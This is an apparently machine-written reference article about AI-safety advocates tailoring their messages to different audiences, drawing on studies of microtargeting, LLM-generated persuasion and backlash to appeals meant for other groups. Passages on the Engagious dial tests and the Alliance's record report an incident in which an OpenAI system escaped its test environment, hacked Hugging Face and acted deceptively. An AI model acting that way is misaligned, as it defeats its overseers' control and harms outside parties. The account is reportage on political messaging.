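# The costs of telling different audiences different things about AI risk

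## What tailored AI risk messaging is

Groups that want governments to regulate artificial intelligence often give different audiences different reasons to worry about it. A campaigner may tell evangelicals that AI threatens humanity's place in creation and tell trade unionists that it threatens wages, even when the campaigner wants both to support the same law. Campaigners on most subjects do something similar. One of the clearest examples in AI politics is a pair of television ads launched on 30 June 2025 by the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit founded that year.

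The Alliance ran one spot on the conservative channels Fox News and Newsmax, and aimed the other at viewers of MSNBC and CNN. In the conservative spot, according to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025), the Republican senator Ted Cruz asks Elon Musk for the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk puts them at about 20 percent. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, then warns that what tech companies call productivity gains will mean eliminating human workers. In the other spot, the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein predicts that nothing will ever have disrupted labour markets as much as AI, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders gives today's jobs 10 or 15 years. Both spots warn of job losses, but only the conservative one mentions the end of humanity.

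Cruz was an odd choice for the ads because he was leading a Senate push that month for a moratorium on state AI laws. Under the proposal, states could draw on a $500 million infrastructure fund only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. Three days before the launch, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Alliance planned to show conservatives, especially in Washington, that their own politicians, including Cruz, had once voiced alarm about superhuman AI "going rogue". The Hill reported a broader aim of strengthening a "strange bedfellows" consensus of left and right against the industry's rush. The Senate soon voted 99 to one to remove the moratorium. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, attributes the failure of a last compromise to Bannon and others, who complained to the office of the senator negotiating it. It is unknown whether the ads changed any votes.

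A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that the sender of a message presents as the reason to care, such as jobs, children or extinction. A *tailored message* is one whose reasons, wording or messenger the sender has chosen for one audience. The Alliance tailored all three. A *common message* goes to every audience in the same form, but it can give several reasons. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, argued to members of Congress that the moratorium could violate states' rights and weaken consumer protections. If every office heard both reasons, the message was common. A slogan can also be common while the advertisements under it vary. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, used the slogan "Protect What's Human" for a campaign of up to $8 million. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation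 Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

Many of these groups exist because of *catastrophic AI risk*, the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether through misuse or by its own actions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their potential concerns about AI. Advocates who worry mainly about extinction therefore have a motive to talk about something else. Not everyone acts on that motive. The Alliance's conservative ad, for example, puts killer robots first.

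### Four degrees of difference

Differences between two messages about AI can be divided into four degrees, from those that matter very little to those that make it impossible to stand by both.

1. **Different emphasis.** The sender gives both audiences the same reasons but changes their order, weight or wording. Co-plaintiffs in a lawsuit of November 2026 came close to this. The Alliance, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued five AI developers to stop them from building new models. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) put bioweapons and cyberattacks to the fore. The statement by Brendan Steinhauser, the Alliance's chief executive, in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* dwelt on systems that their makers cannot reliably control and on companies that hand AI research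 over to AI.

2. **Different reasons.** One audience hears a reason that the other does not hear at all. On the clips that The Hill quoted, the Alliance's spots belong here, because extinction appears in one and not in the other, though the shared warning about jobs keeps them close to a difference of emphasis. Religious appeals go further. Steinhauser told Woolf that much of the unease on the right comes from a belief that God made human beings in his image and that nothing should supersede them. An appeal to that belief gives an evangelical a reason that a secular viewer of CNN may not share.

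3. **Different factual claims.** The sender describes the technology or its dangers differently to different people. No single group need do this for the clash to exist, because allies supply it between them. Peyton Hornberger, who runs communications for the Alliance, described to Woolf "two big buckets" of concern, immediate harms and existential threats. In the same article the investor Roger McNamee, also a critic of the industry, denied that a statistical process applied to stored data could pose an existential risk at all, except by throwing so many people out of work that they revolt. An organisation that gave Hornberger's account to one audience and McNamee's to another would be telling one of them something it believed to be false.

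4. **Different policy requests.** The sender asks one audience to support one law and another audience to support a different one. Again the clearest contrast comes from two allies. Bannon and Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington in September 2026, and both called for significant restrictions on AI. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* sets out what each wanted. Sanders called for an immediate pause until scientists had established clear safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans in every domain) and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and a China cut off from American AI.

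Messages to different audiences can contradict each other only in their factual claims or policy requests. The test is to join the two messages with "and" and see whether the result is consistent. A person can sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone and that it will take your job, since both can be true. Putting children first in one speech and workers first in another is also consistent, because a change in emphasis doesn't deny anything about either group. But the claim that AI poses an existential risk of its own contradicts the claim that it can't pose one.

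Two requests conflict if one government could not grant both. Sanders's call for a pause conflicts with Bannon's call for a slower pace, at least while the pause lasts, because developers cannot stop work and merely slow it down at the same time. Their demands on China, a treaty and a technology embargo, are harder to classify. The two are politically at odds, but the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union during the Cold War while restricting what the Soviets could buy. Requests that differ without conflicting may also be parts or stages of one programme.

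The Alliance's own record is such a case. In June 2025 Steinhauser defended the states' freedom to legislate. In May 2026 he joined Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies in a letter that, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), urged the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release. By November his group wanted a court to block the development of new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, connects the rising alarm to incidents in between, including one in July in which an OpenAI system hacked another AI company. So the group may have asked for more because the evidence had grown, and its requests for tests in spring and a halt in autumn don't contradict each other. Still, someone who signed up for the tests could fairly ask whether the group had planned to seek a halt all along.

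Reasons and claims are also harder to separate than a numbered list implies, because reasons rest on claims. A warning about mass layoffs presupposes that AI systems can do the work, while a warning that companies are selling an overgrown text predictor presupposes that they mostly can't. Bracy's *The Critics are Right* discusses a dispute of this kind on the American left, where critics accuse progressives of dismissing AI as "fancy autocomplete" and so leaving the subject to a populist right that takes it seriously. A campaign that set out only to give different reasons, by warning unions about layoffs and telling sceptics that AI is autocomplete, would end up describing the same technology in two incompatible ways.

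Tailoring also becomes dishonest when an advocate gives different audiences different rankings of her concerns. If she tells parents that her main concern is children and tells defence hawks that it is China, at most one of these statements about her priorities is true, even if both dangers are real.

### Why compatible messages can still look opportunistic

A listener usually assumes that the reason a speaker gives her is the speaker's own. If she later comes across the version for another audience, she learns that the choice of reason depended on the audience. Although nothing she heard was false, she can no longer infer the speaker's beliefs from the message. Those beliefs matter to her because they are her best guide to what the speaker will do when a bill is being amended and someone has to decide which parts to give up.

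How bad tailoring is depends on whether the speaker believes all the reasons he gives. If he does, he is choosing among his own beliefs, like a doctor who talks to one patient about lung cancer and to another about the price of cigarettes. If he does not, he is open to the *opportunism charge* that critics often make, which is that an advocate uses whatever reason works without believing it. Viewers cannot tell which is true from an advertisement alone, and the Alliance's spots are especially hard to judge because the group built them from other people's words. Musk was certainly not an ally, since his company was among the five that the Alliance sued in November 2026.

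Being open about tailoring helps, but only partly. The Alliance did not hide that it had made two ads, and Hornberger described both sets of concerns to one reporter. Observers also don't always treat skill with several audiences as a fault. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* credits the influence of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington policy group, partly to its ability to address the concerns of every camp on the right.

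A group can also face suspicion without telling different audiences different things. Humans First describes itself as a grassroots conservative group that wants an "America First AI policy", and its chair is a longtime figure in the Tea Party movement. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that conservative outlets still disavowed the group and that it was accused of being a front aligned with the left. Whether or not it is true, that accusation is about whom the group speaks for, so a consistent message would not answer it.

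### The camps

The people who send and receive these messages fall into rough camps that overlap a good deal. Catastrophic-risk groups, such as the Alliance and the Future of Life Institute, want rules mainly because they fear mass death or loss of control. Many of their funders come from effective altruism, a movement concerned with humanity's long-term welfare. AI ethics critics, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, give priority to the harms of existing systems, including bias, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and environmental damage from data centres. Populists on the left, such as Sanders, and on the right, such as Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, oppose the power of large technology companies. Those on the right also warn of threats to family and faith. The AI companies are divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026,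 while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation. The technology right, whose best-known figures are the investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, sees AI as a race with China and wants light rules and *preemption*, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

Two of these camps, the catastrophic-risk groups and the ethics critics, agree that AI needs regulating but have spent years attacking each other's reasons. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* describes ethicists who dismiss extinction as "end-of-days hype", or as a trick to distract from the harm that products already do. It also describes catastrophic-risk advocates who treat present harms as trivial compared with the disasters they fear. A message tailored to either camp may therefore insult the other.

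Most elected Republicans belong to none of the camps. The American Conservative places them in a large, loosely committed middle that is friendly to business and open to persuasion within limits. All tailoring depends on sorting audiences, which is a matter of judgment. The American Conservative counts Cruz in this middle, as someone who may be honestly trying to balance the interests, whereas Woolf lists him among Silicon Valley's friends in Congress.

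### Three costs

*Inconsistency* is the loss of trust that results when people notice that a speaker's messages differ. People have the most reason to distrust a speaker whose claims or requests contradict each other, but they may also lose trust in one who only gives different reasons to different audiences.

People can notice that the messages differ only if they see more than one of them. The second cost, *context collapse*, makes this more likely. It is the merging of separate audiences into one, typically online, so that a speaker can no longer address them separately. People who see a message meant for someone else are an *overhearing audience*. An article in The Hill was enough to create one for the Alliance's two spots, because it described both on the day they launched. Dividing the organisation as well as the message does not obviously help. Safety advocates tried this in the 2026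 midterm elections, with a separate super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) for each party.

The third cost, *coalition strain*, can arise even if every speaker is sincere and nobody overhears anything. Partners who joined for different reasons may want different laws, and a frame they all accept can hide this until someone has to draft a law. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said members of the alliance that beat the moratorium easily agreed on what they did not want, but that it was harder to settle what they did want. Opposing the moratorium only required voting to delete a provision, and nearly every senator did so. Bannon and Sanders both opposed the moratorium, but fourteen months later, at the same conference, they disagreed about whether AI development should stop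 or slow down.

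## How much tailoring gains

These costs should be weighed against what tailoring gains. To measure the gain, researchers have to compare a tailored message with the best single message the same campaign could have sent to everyone. If a tailored ad does better than no ad, or than an untested single ad, the tailoring may not be the reason. Several teams have tested tailored messages against the best single message on subjects such as immigration, NATO and digital privacy. The tests on AI risk are less rigorous and mostly show which messages people prefer.

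### Matching ads to viewers

In *microtargeting*, a much-studied form of tailoring, a campaign uses data about people to decide which message each of them sees. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and three colleagues tested it in 2022 and published the results in 2023 as *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first divided more than 23,000 people at random into groups. A control group received basic facts about a policy, and each of the other groups watched one of many video ads about it. Some ads supported President Biden's immigration bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, and others opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

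In the second phase, more than 5,000 participants saw either the bare facts, an ad picked at random, the ad that had done best overall in the first phase, or an ad that a machine-learning model had picked for people like them. The model used between one and four of their characteristics. Ads matched on a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than the ad that had done best overall. Matching on several characteristics was no more effective than matching on one. This suits AI campaigners, who mostly sort people by one characteristic, such as their party or whether they have children.

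A ratio doesn't show how many people changed their minds, though. An extra 70 percent would be about two points if the best common ad raised support by three points, but only about a third of a point if it raised support by half a point. The gain also varied a lot between the two policies. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the paper, reports that the targeted ads on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best common ad. If 70 percent is an average of the two policies, the gain on basic income must have been much smaller.

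Targeting did worse in a second experiment, where the campaign could choose which issue to raise with each person. Tappin's team found no evidence that this beat sending everyone one well-tested ad, though it clearly beat sending untested ads. So some of the gain that campaigns credit to targeting probably comes from testing, which can also improve a single message for everyone. An AI group that gives several audiences different reasons for one law is closer to the first experiment. A group that talks to parents about chatbots and to defence hawks about chip exports is closer to the second, so it has less reason to expect a gain from targeting.

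Some evidence suggests that the gains are concentrated among people who don't identify with a party. In a draft paper, Harukawa (2021) randomly assigned five real anti-Biden ads to one group of respondents, used their reactions to train a targeting algorithm, and let it choose ads for another group. The targeting had no significant average effect on partisans, but it increased dislike of Biden by 8.7 points among people with no party who had not yet voted. A large effect in one subgroup of one study may well be due to chance. If it is real, it is encouraging for AI campaigners, because views on AI do not yet divide firmly along party lines.

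### Messages written for one reader

Tappin's team chose among finished ads. A language model can instead write a new message for each reader, which should be the best case for tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this with GPT-4 on 8,587 Americans in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Participants reported ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each supporting a position on one of four issues. Some participants read a message based on one to nine of their own characteristics, some read one based on characteristics that were not theirs, some read a generic message written without any information about them, and a control group read nothing. The table gives the rise in support over the control group, in percentage points.

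| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to the wrong characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Overall, the generic messages did slightly better than the tailored ones, but the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.226). The generic messages were significantly better on China and NATO. No messages worked on renewable energy, perhaps because almost everyone already agreed. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not reliably help. Messages based on the wrong characteristics were only half as persuasive as generic ones, so tailoring could make a campaign less persuasive if it misjudges its audience.

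Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best case for a policy may depend little on the audience. GPT-4 may lack accurate information about what particular groups believe. Or it may reduce a varied group to a stereotype and write something that puts real members off. Human campaigners can go wrong in the last two ways too. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, points to the young, progressive, highly political staff of the 2016 Clinton campaign, who may have mistaken what worked on them for what worked on swing voters. AI safety staff who write for evangelicals or union members often differ from their audience at least as much.

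The sample leaned liberal, and the experiment tested only one model and one way of instructing it. Teeny and Matz warned against concluding too much from the result, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that it did not show that personalisation cannot work.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, did find a small gain. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to tell the model what the person already thought about the issue and why. The other two used personal data to train the model itself, or to train a second model that picked the most persuasive of several replies. Together these methods added 0.43 points (95 percent confidence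 interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points.

In the same experiment, telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times as much as personalisation. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a campaign that copied them carelessly would replace the risk to its credibility from tailoring with a risk from inaccuracy. The advantage of facts may also not be general, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on which model is doing the persuading.

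Other experiments mostly found small gains too. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, with no sign that customised messages beat a single generic one. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports more favourable results. In four studies, people rated political ads as more persuasive when the style matched their personality, and the paper estimates that such matching would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. But people's ratings of an ad are easier to shift than their opinion of the policy, and the paper calls the effects "rather small".

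Given the results above, there is no consensus that personalisation is decisive, although *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes one. It cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent, a much bigger number than those above. An increase of that size takes an even chance to about 64 percent. If the personalised model was compared with human debaters, the figure would also include any advantage the model had without personalisation.

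*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the gain from tailoring can survive a warning. People saw pop-up warnings about ads tailored to their personality, and the tailored ads kept an advantage. But learning that an ad suits your personality is milder than learning that its sender gives your political opponents a different reason.

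### Moral reframing

The experiments described so far leave the content of the tailored message to an algorithm. People can also tailor messages themselves through *moral reframing*, a method that the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer did much to develop. It draws on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In surveys, liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives spread their weight more evenly over all five. Advocates tend to argue from their own moral concerns. Feinberg and Willer advise them to argue for the same policy from the listener's concerns instead.

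*Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* shows how researchers put this into practice. They surveyed people to find out which values were associated with opposition to masks, and settled on loyalty to America and personal liberty. They then made videos that defended masks by appealing to those values, to compare with a purely scientific video and one that did not mention the benefits of masks. A campaigner for AI testing could similarly tell liberals that untested systems treat job applicants unfairly, and tell conservatives that the country should not depend on machines its citizens cannot control.

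The evidence for reframing is mixed. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* reviews a series of studies on four moral issues and accepts that they support some effect. But it objects that they never properly tested whether arguments from care and fairness also work on conservatives, who share those concerns. If they do, an advocate could make those arguments to everyone. The review also describes an experiment with one-sentence arguments, in which liberals moved about as far towards liberal positions whether the sentence appealed to their own values of care and fairness or to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

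Attempts to extend the technique have partly succeeded. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* applied it to Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in two studies. The key test is whether an argument works better on the side whose values it matches. In the second study, that difference was not significant for two of the three outcomes and was borderline for the third. In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, messages about care and fairness made people more willing to vote for a candidate who favoured refugees, but did not change their opinions of refugee policy, their worry about the number of refugees, or anything they did for refugees.

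Moral reframing was also one of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models in 2025, and it did significantly worse than simply telling the models to be persuasive. The study tested how well language models use the technique in conversation, so a skilled human writer might do better. Moral reframing probably helps with some issues and some audiences, but a campaign should not count on it without testing the particular message.

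### Message tests about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method, *maximum difference scaling*, prevents people from rating every message highly.

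Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. The three messages about children were the most consistent. Existential risk came last, ranking worst or second-worst among most groups of respondents and only fourth of six even among 18- to 24-year-olds. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An attack with such weapons is a catastrophic risk, so campaigners may be able to talk to those audiences about mass death without talking about extinction.

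Trippenbach and colleagues present their results as a case for changing what campaigns talk about, but the results also support using the same message for everyone. If jobs and children do well with every group, a campaign can raise them with any audience. A campaign could still tailor its message a little. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, for example, and those aged 35 to 44 were more interested in mental health than others were. It is unclear whether a campaign would gain much by following such differences, because nobody in the test received a tailored message.

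A ranking also cannot show how persuasive any theme is, because the six themes would still have an order whether all of them persuaded people or none did. There was no control group, and respondents were predicting their own behaviour. The focus groups give reason to doubt the predictions about jobs in particular. Participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

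Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* presents this test as joint work by that think tank, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. The people who ran it want campaigners to mobilise people around everyday harms, then use that support to push for structural rules, such as safety testing before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that the second step may fail and that campaigns could win only parental controls for chatbots.

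The research firm Engagious ran *dial tests*, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, to see which parts of a message win them over or put them off. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Engagious expected that a script would have to start with people's current worries about AI to earn the credibility to introduce catastrophic risks.

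In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They were less receptive to the case for worrying about catastrophe, which relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This casts doubt on the Alliance for Secure AI's decision, the year before, to open an ad for conservative channels with Musk's estimate of the odds of annihilation.

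Between the rounds, details emerged of the July incident in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with a simple account of how the system had escaped its test environment, attacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the account had a "sizable persuasive effect", and risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

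The resulting script begins with present problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then covers Hugging Face, followed by future catastrophes, including AI that threatens humanity on its own. It ends with policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips. Engagious' main conclusion is that this one narrative works with men and women of both ideologies. It gives everyone the same set of reasons and, unlike the strategy Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, it includes catastrophe. The two tests' results may differ simply because one test took place before a real incident and the other after it.

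Conservatives worried more about China than liberals did, and they preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. A speaker could address most of these differences by changing only the emphasis, spending more time on chips with conservatives and on enforcement with liberals.

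These results deserve caution because focus groups are small and participants hear one another's opinions. Engagious names no client and gives neither the number of participants nor the dial scores, so readers cannot check how large a "sizable" effect was. Besides the incident, Engagious made other changes to the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better, and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. The narrative may work well enough for both sides, but Engagious did not test it against versions written for each side, which might work better.

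### Weighing the gain against the costs

The following formula is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any study. It gives the net advantage of tailoring over a common message, in percentage points of support, averaged over everyone the campaign reaches:

net advantage = g − p·b − q·d

Here g is the gain from tailoring; p is the chance that a person overhears a message meant for another audience; b is the support lost to backlash when that happens; q is the chance that a person learns that the sender says both things; and d is the support lost because that person then trusts the sender less.

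Suppose, using invented numbers, that g is 2, b is 8 and d is 10. If one person in ten overhears the other message (p = 0.10) and one in twenty learns that the sender says both (q = 0.05), the losses are 0.8 and 0.5 points, and tailoring gains 0.7 points overall. If the messages stay the same but p and q double, the losses rise to 1.6 and 1.0 points, and tailoring loses 0.6 points overall. As long as q is half of p, tailoring breaks even when p is about 0.15.

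When tailoring gains less, much less leakage is enough to cancel the benefit. If g is 0.43, as Hackenburg and colleagues measured for personalised conversations, and the other assumptions stay the same, tailoring stops being better than a common message once about one person in thirty overhears. If g is zero, which Hackenburg and Margetts could not rule out, any leak that loses support makes tailoring worse than a common message. A campaign choosing among tested ads for one policy, as in Tappin's first experiment, could gain more from tailoring and so could tolerate more leaks.

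The formula simplifies in several ways. It treats b as a loss, but someone who overhears a message may like it. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, even messages written for the wrong reader raised support by about three points. Few of those readers seem to have noticed the mismatch, though, since they were only 2.8 points more likely than readers of correctly tailored messages to say the message would best persuade someone very different from themselves. The two chances are also linked, because overhearing the other message is one of the main ways to learn that the sender says both.

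The formula also ignores time. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some of their participants after a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. If distrust lasts longer than that, a group that needs the same legislators and voters next year should give d more weight than a group running a single campaign. The formula also leaves out strain within coalitions, whose members can fall out over a bill even if p and q are zero.

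Of the two losses, b is the easier to measure, because an experimenter only has to show people an appeal written for somebody else.

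## How people react to appeals meant for others

Political scientists have studied how people react to appeals meant for others mostly in the case of candidates for office. Hersh and Schaffner (2013), in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, found that voters rarely preferred a promise to their own group over a promise to people in general. Voters outside the group rated the candidate enough lower to cancel any gain from the targeting.

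### An invented candidate

Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner made up a congressional candidate named Williams, so nobody could already have an opinion of him. They compared three conditions. In the general condition, people read that Williams would work hard for the middle class. In the targeted condition, union households, gun owners, born-again Christians and Latinos each read a promise to their own group. Latinos, for example, read that Williams would represent the interests of Latinos in Congress. In the mistargeted condition, people outside a group read the promise meant for that group.

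Latinos rated Williams about the same, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether he promised to work for Latinos or for the middle class, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*. Non-Latinos rated him about 25 points lower when he promised to work for Latinos. Real campaigns often send appeals meant for Latinos to other people. Hersh estimated that a quarter of the people campaigns target as Latino do not identify that way, and he found himself listed in a campaign database as an unmarried Protestant, although he is married and Jewish. On those figures, the non-Latinos on a mailing list of supposed Latinos would lower Williams's average rating by about six points. The actual Latinos on the list would have to rate him about eight points higher to offset that loss, but their ratings hardly rose.

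*When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011), an earlier version of the research, shows where the losses come from. In October 2010, 2,500 respondents to a national survey read about a candidate named Williams, who had vowed to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. The survey randomly varied the group and whether Williams was a Democrat or a Republican, making eight versions. Respondents then said how likely they would be to vote for him.

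Williams's average score was near 50 when he courted the middle class, whichever party he belonged to, and usually about 30 when he courted a narrower group. The table shows how many points each narrower promise changed his score compared with the promise to the middle class, calculated by adding up the coefficients of Hersh and Schaffner's regression. It counts born-again Christians as the religious conservatives.

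| Williams's party and promise | Members of the group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Republican, to Latinos | +18 | −22 |
| Democrat, to Latinos | 0 | −19 |
| Republican, to unions | −13 | −22 |
| Democrat, to unions | +6 | −18 |
| Republican, to religious conservatives | +23 | −30 |
| Democrat, to religious conservatives | −10 | −36 |

Every appeal lowered support for Williams among people outside the targeted group. Among group members, only the 23-point gain for a Republican who courted religious conservatives was statistically reliable. A mailing with that promise would gain more support than it lost as long as fewer than about 43 percent of its readers were outsiders. The promise would lose support overall if everyone heard it, because only about a third of the sample were born-again Christians.

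The estimates for Latinos and union members are much less reliable. Each group made up about 7 percent of the sample, so only about 20 of its members read each version. Among Latinos with no firm party loyalty, the Republican's promise to Latinos did far worse than his promise to the middle class, the opposite of the result for Latinos as a whole.

The penalty among outsiders may also be smaller than it looks. Up to 86 percent of Americans place themselves somewhere in the middle class, so the general promise applied to nearly everyone. Because no version left out the promise, some of the 20 or 30 points may be support that Williams never won, rather than support he lost by courting someone else. Respondents also knew only his party and one promise, and people who know very little tend to react strongly to anything new. About a third of them answered "not sure", and Hersh and Schaffner left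 them out of the analysis. If those people were mostly indifferent to the promise, the average penalty across all voters would be smaller.

The experiment measured persuasion, but campaigns often target people to get them to act. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of campaign speeches which estimated that Democratic campaigns appeal to their base about 56 percent of the time and Republican campaigns about 45 percent, and that such speeches can raise turnout. Targeted appeals may likewise help an AI group get evangelicals to call their senators, a benefit that ratings of Williams would not measure.

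### Courting Latinos in front of everyone else

Hersh and Schaffner's outsiders were everyone who did not belong to the group. The political scientist Mara Ostfeld studied one set of outsiders, white Democrats, in *The New White Flight* (2019). They are allies of the Latino voters their party courts, much as a trade unionist and an evangelical might be allies in a campaign for an AI law. Ostfeld ran three experiments. The details here come from *White Democrats less likely to support presidential candidates who court Latino voters*, published by The Journalist's Resource.

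In June 2012, Ostfeld showed 578 white adults, 48 percent of them Democrats or Democratic leaners, one of two ads from Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. The ads had the same pictures and message, but one was in English and the other was partly in Spanish, with English subtitles. White Democrats who saw the partly Spanish ad were about 11 points less favourable to Obama than those who saw the English one. White Republicans rated him low either way.

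The other two experiments took place in October 2016 and used a mock news homepage. Its top headline read either "Hillary Courts Latino Voters" or "Hillary Courts Undecided Voters", and the rest of the page was the same. Among 343 white adults on an online work platform, Democrats who saw the Latino headline were almost 10 points less likely to plan to vote for Hillary Clinton. When Ostfeld repeated the test with 269 white adults from a survey firm, the Latino headline made Democrats about 9 points less likely to choose Clinton and about 11 points more likely to choose Donald Trump.

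These samples are small. If about half of the 269 were Democrats, as in 2012, then about 67 Democrats saw each headline, and a difference of nine points is about six people. But all three experiments had results in the same direction, with different samples and materials in different years, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

Experiments with Spanish-language appeals have had more mixed results. Flores and Coppock (2018), in *Do Bilinguals Respond More Favorably to Candidate Advertisements*, showed large samples of bilingual and English-only Americans ads that three real candidates had made in both English and Spanish. The candidates were Jeb Bush, who ran for president, and Vela and Coffman, who ran for Congress. According to The Journalist's Resource, the Spanish ads made bilingual viewers like Bush somewhat more but did not help the other two. English-only viewers reacted badly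 to both congressional candidates, and were 18.7 points less likely to pick Coffman after his Spanish ad. Some of that reaction may be irritation at an ad they could not understand, which Ostfeld ruled out in her study by using subtitles.

Coffman and Bush were both white Republicans, so neither race nor party explains why Bush did better. Flores and Coppock suggest that viewers found Bush more authentic because he speaks better Spanish and people know his wife is of Mexican heritage.

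Fluency also mattered in *Se Habla Español* (Zárate, Quezada-Llanes and Armenta, 2023), which compared a candidate speaking English with the same candidate speaking fluent or poor Spanish. According to *A Comment on "Se Habla Español"* (Cruz Cortés, Lee and colleagues), fluent Spanish raised support among Hispanic voters for both an Anglo (non-Hispanic white) and a Hispanic candidate, while poor Spanish did not help the Anglo candidate and reduced support for the Hispanic one. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Anglo voters to look for a backlash. According to a conference summary, *Se Habla Espanol* (Zarate and Armenta), Anglo voters were also more supportive of a candidate who spoke Spanish.

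It is unclear how to reconcile this with Ostfeld's results. Anglo voters may admire a politician who has learned another language but react differently to news that a party is pursuing another group's votes. Ostfeld told The Journalist's Resource that many white people feel threatened when they see Latinos get attention, because it makes them think about their own role in American politics. *Unity Versus Uniformity* (Ostfeld, 2021), her study of Latino viewers, found that Spanish-language ads made them think Latinos had more collective political power. If white viewers draw the same conclusion, the ads may worry them for the same reason they encourage Latinos.

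Other studies, which do not involve Spanish, suggest that mistargeting is often harmless. Kang (2024), in *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*, showed 1,137 American adults sets of messages from a fictional Senate candidate. The messages were based on a real campaign's emails and television ads. Seeing messages meant for other voters sometimes hurt the candidate and sometimes helped. Showing people sets of messages is more realistic than showing them a single vow from Williams, because real campaigns tell voters several things at once.

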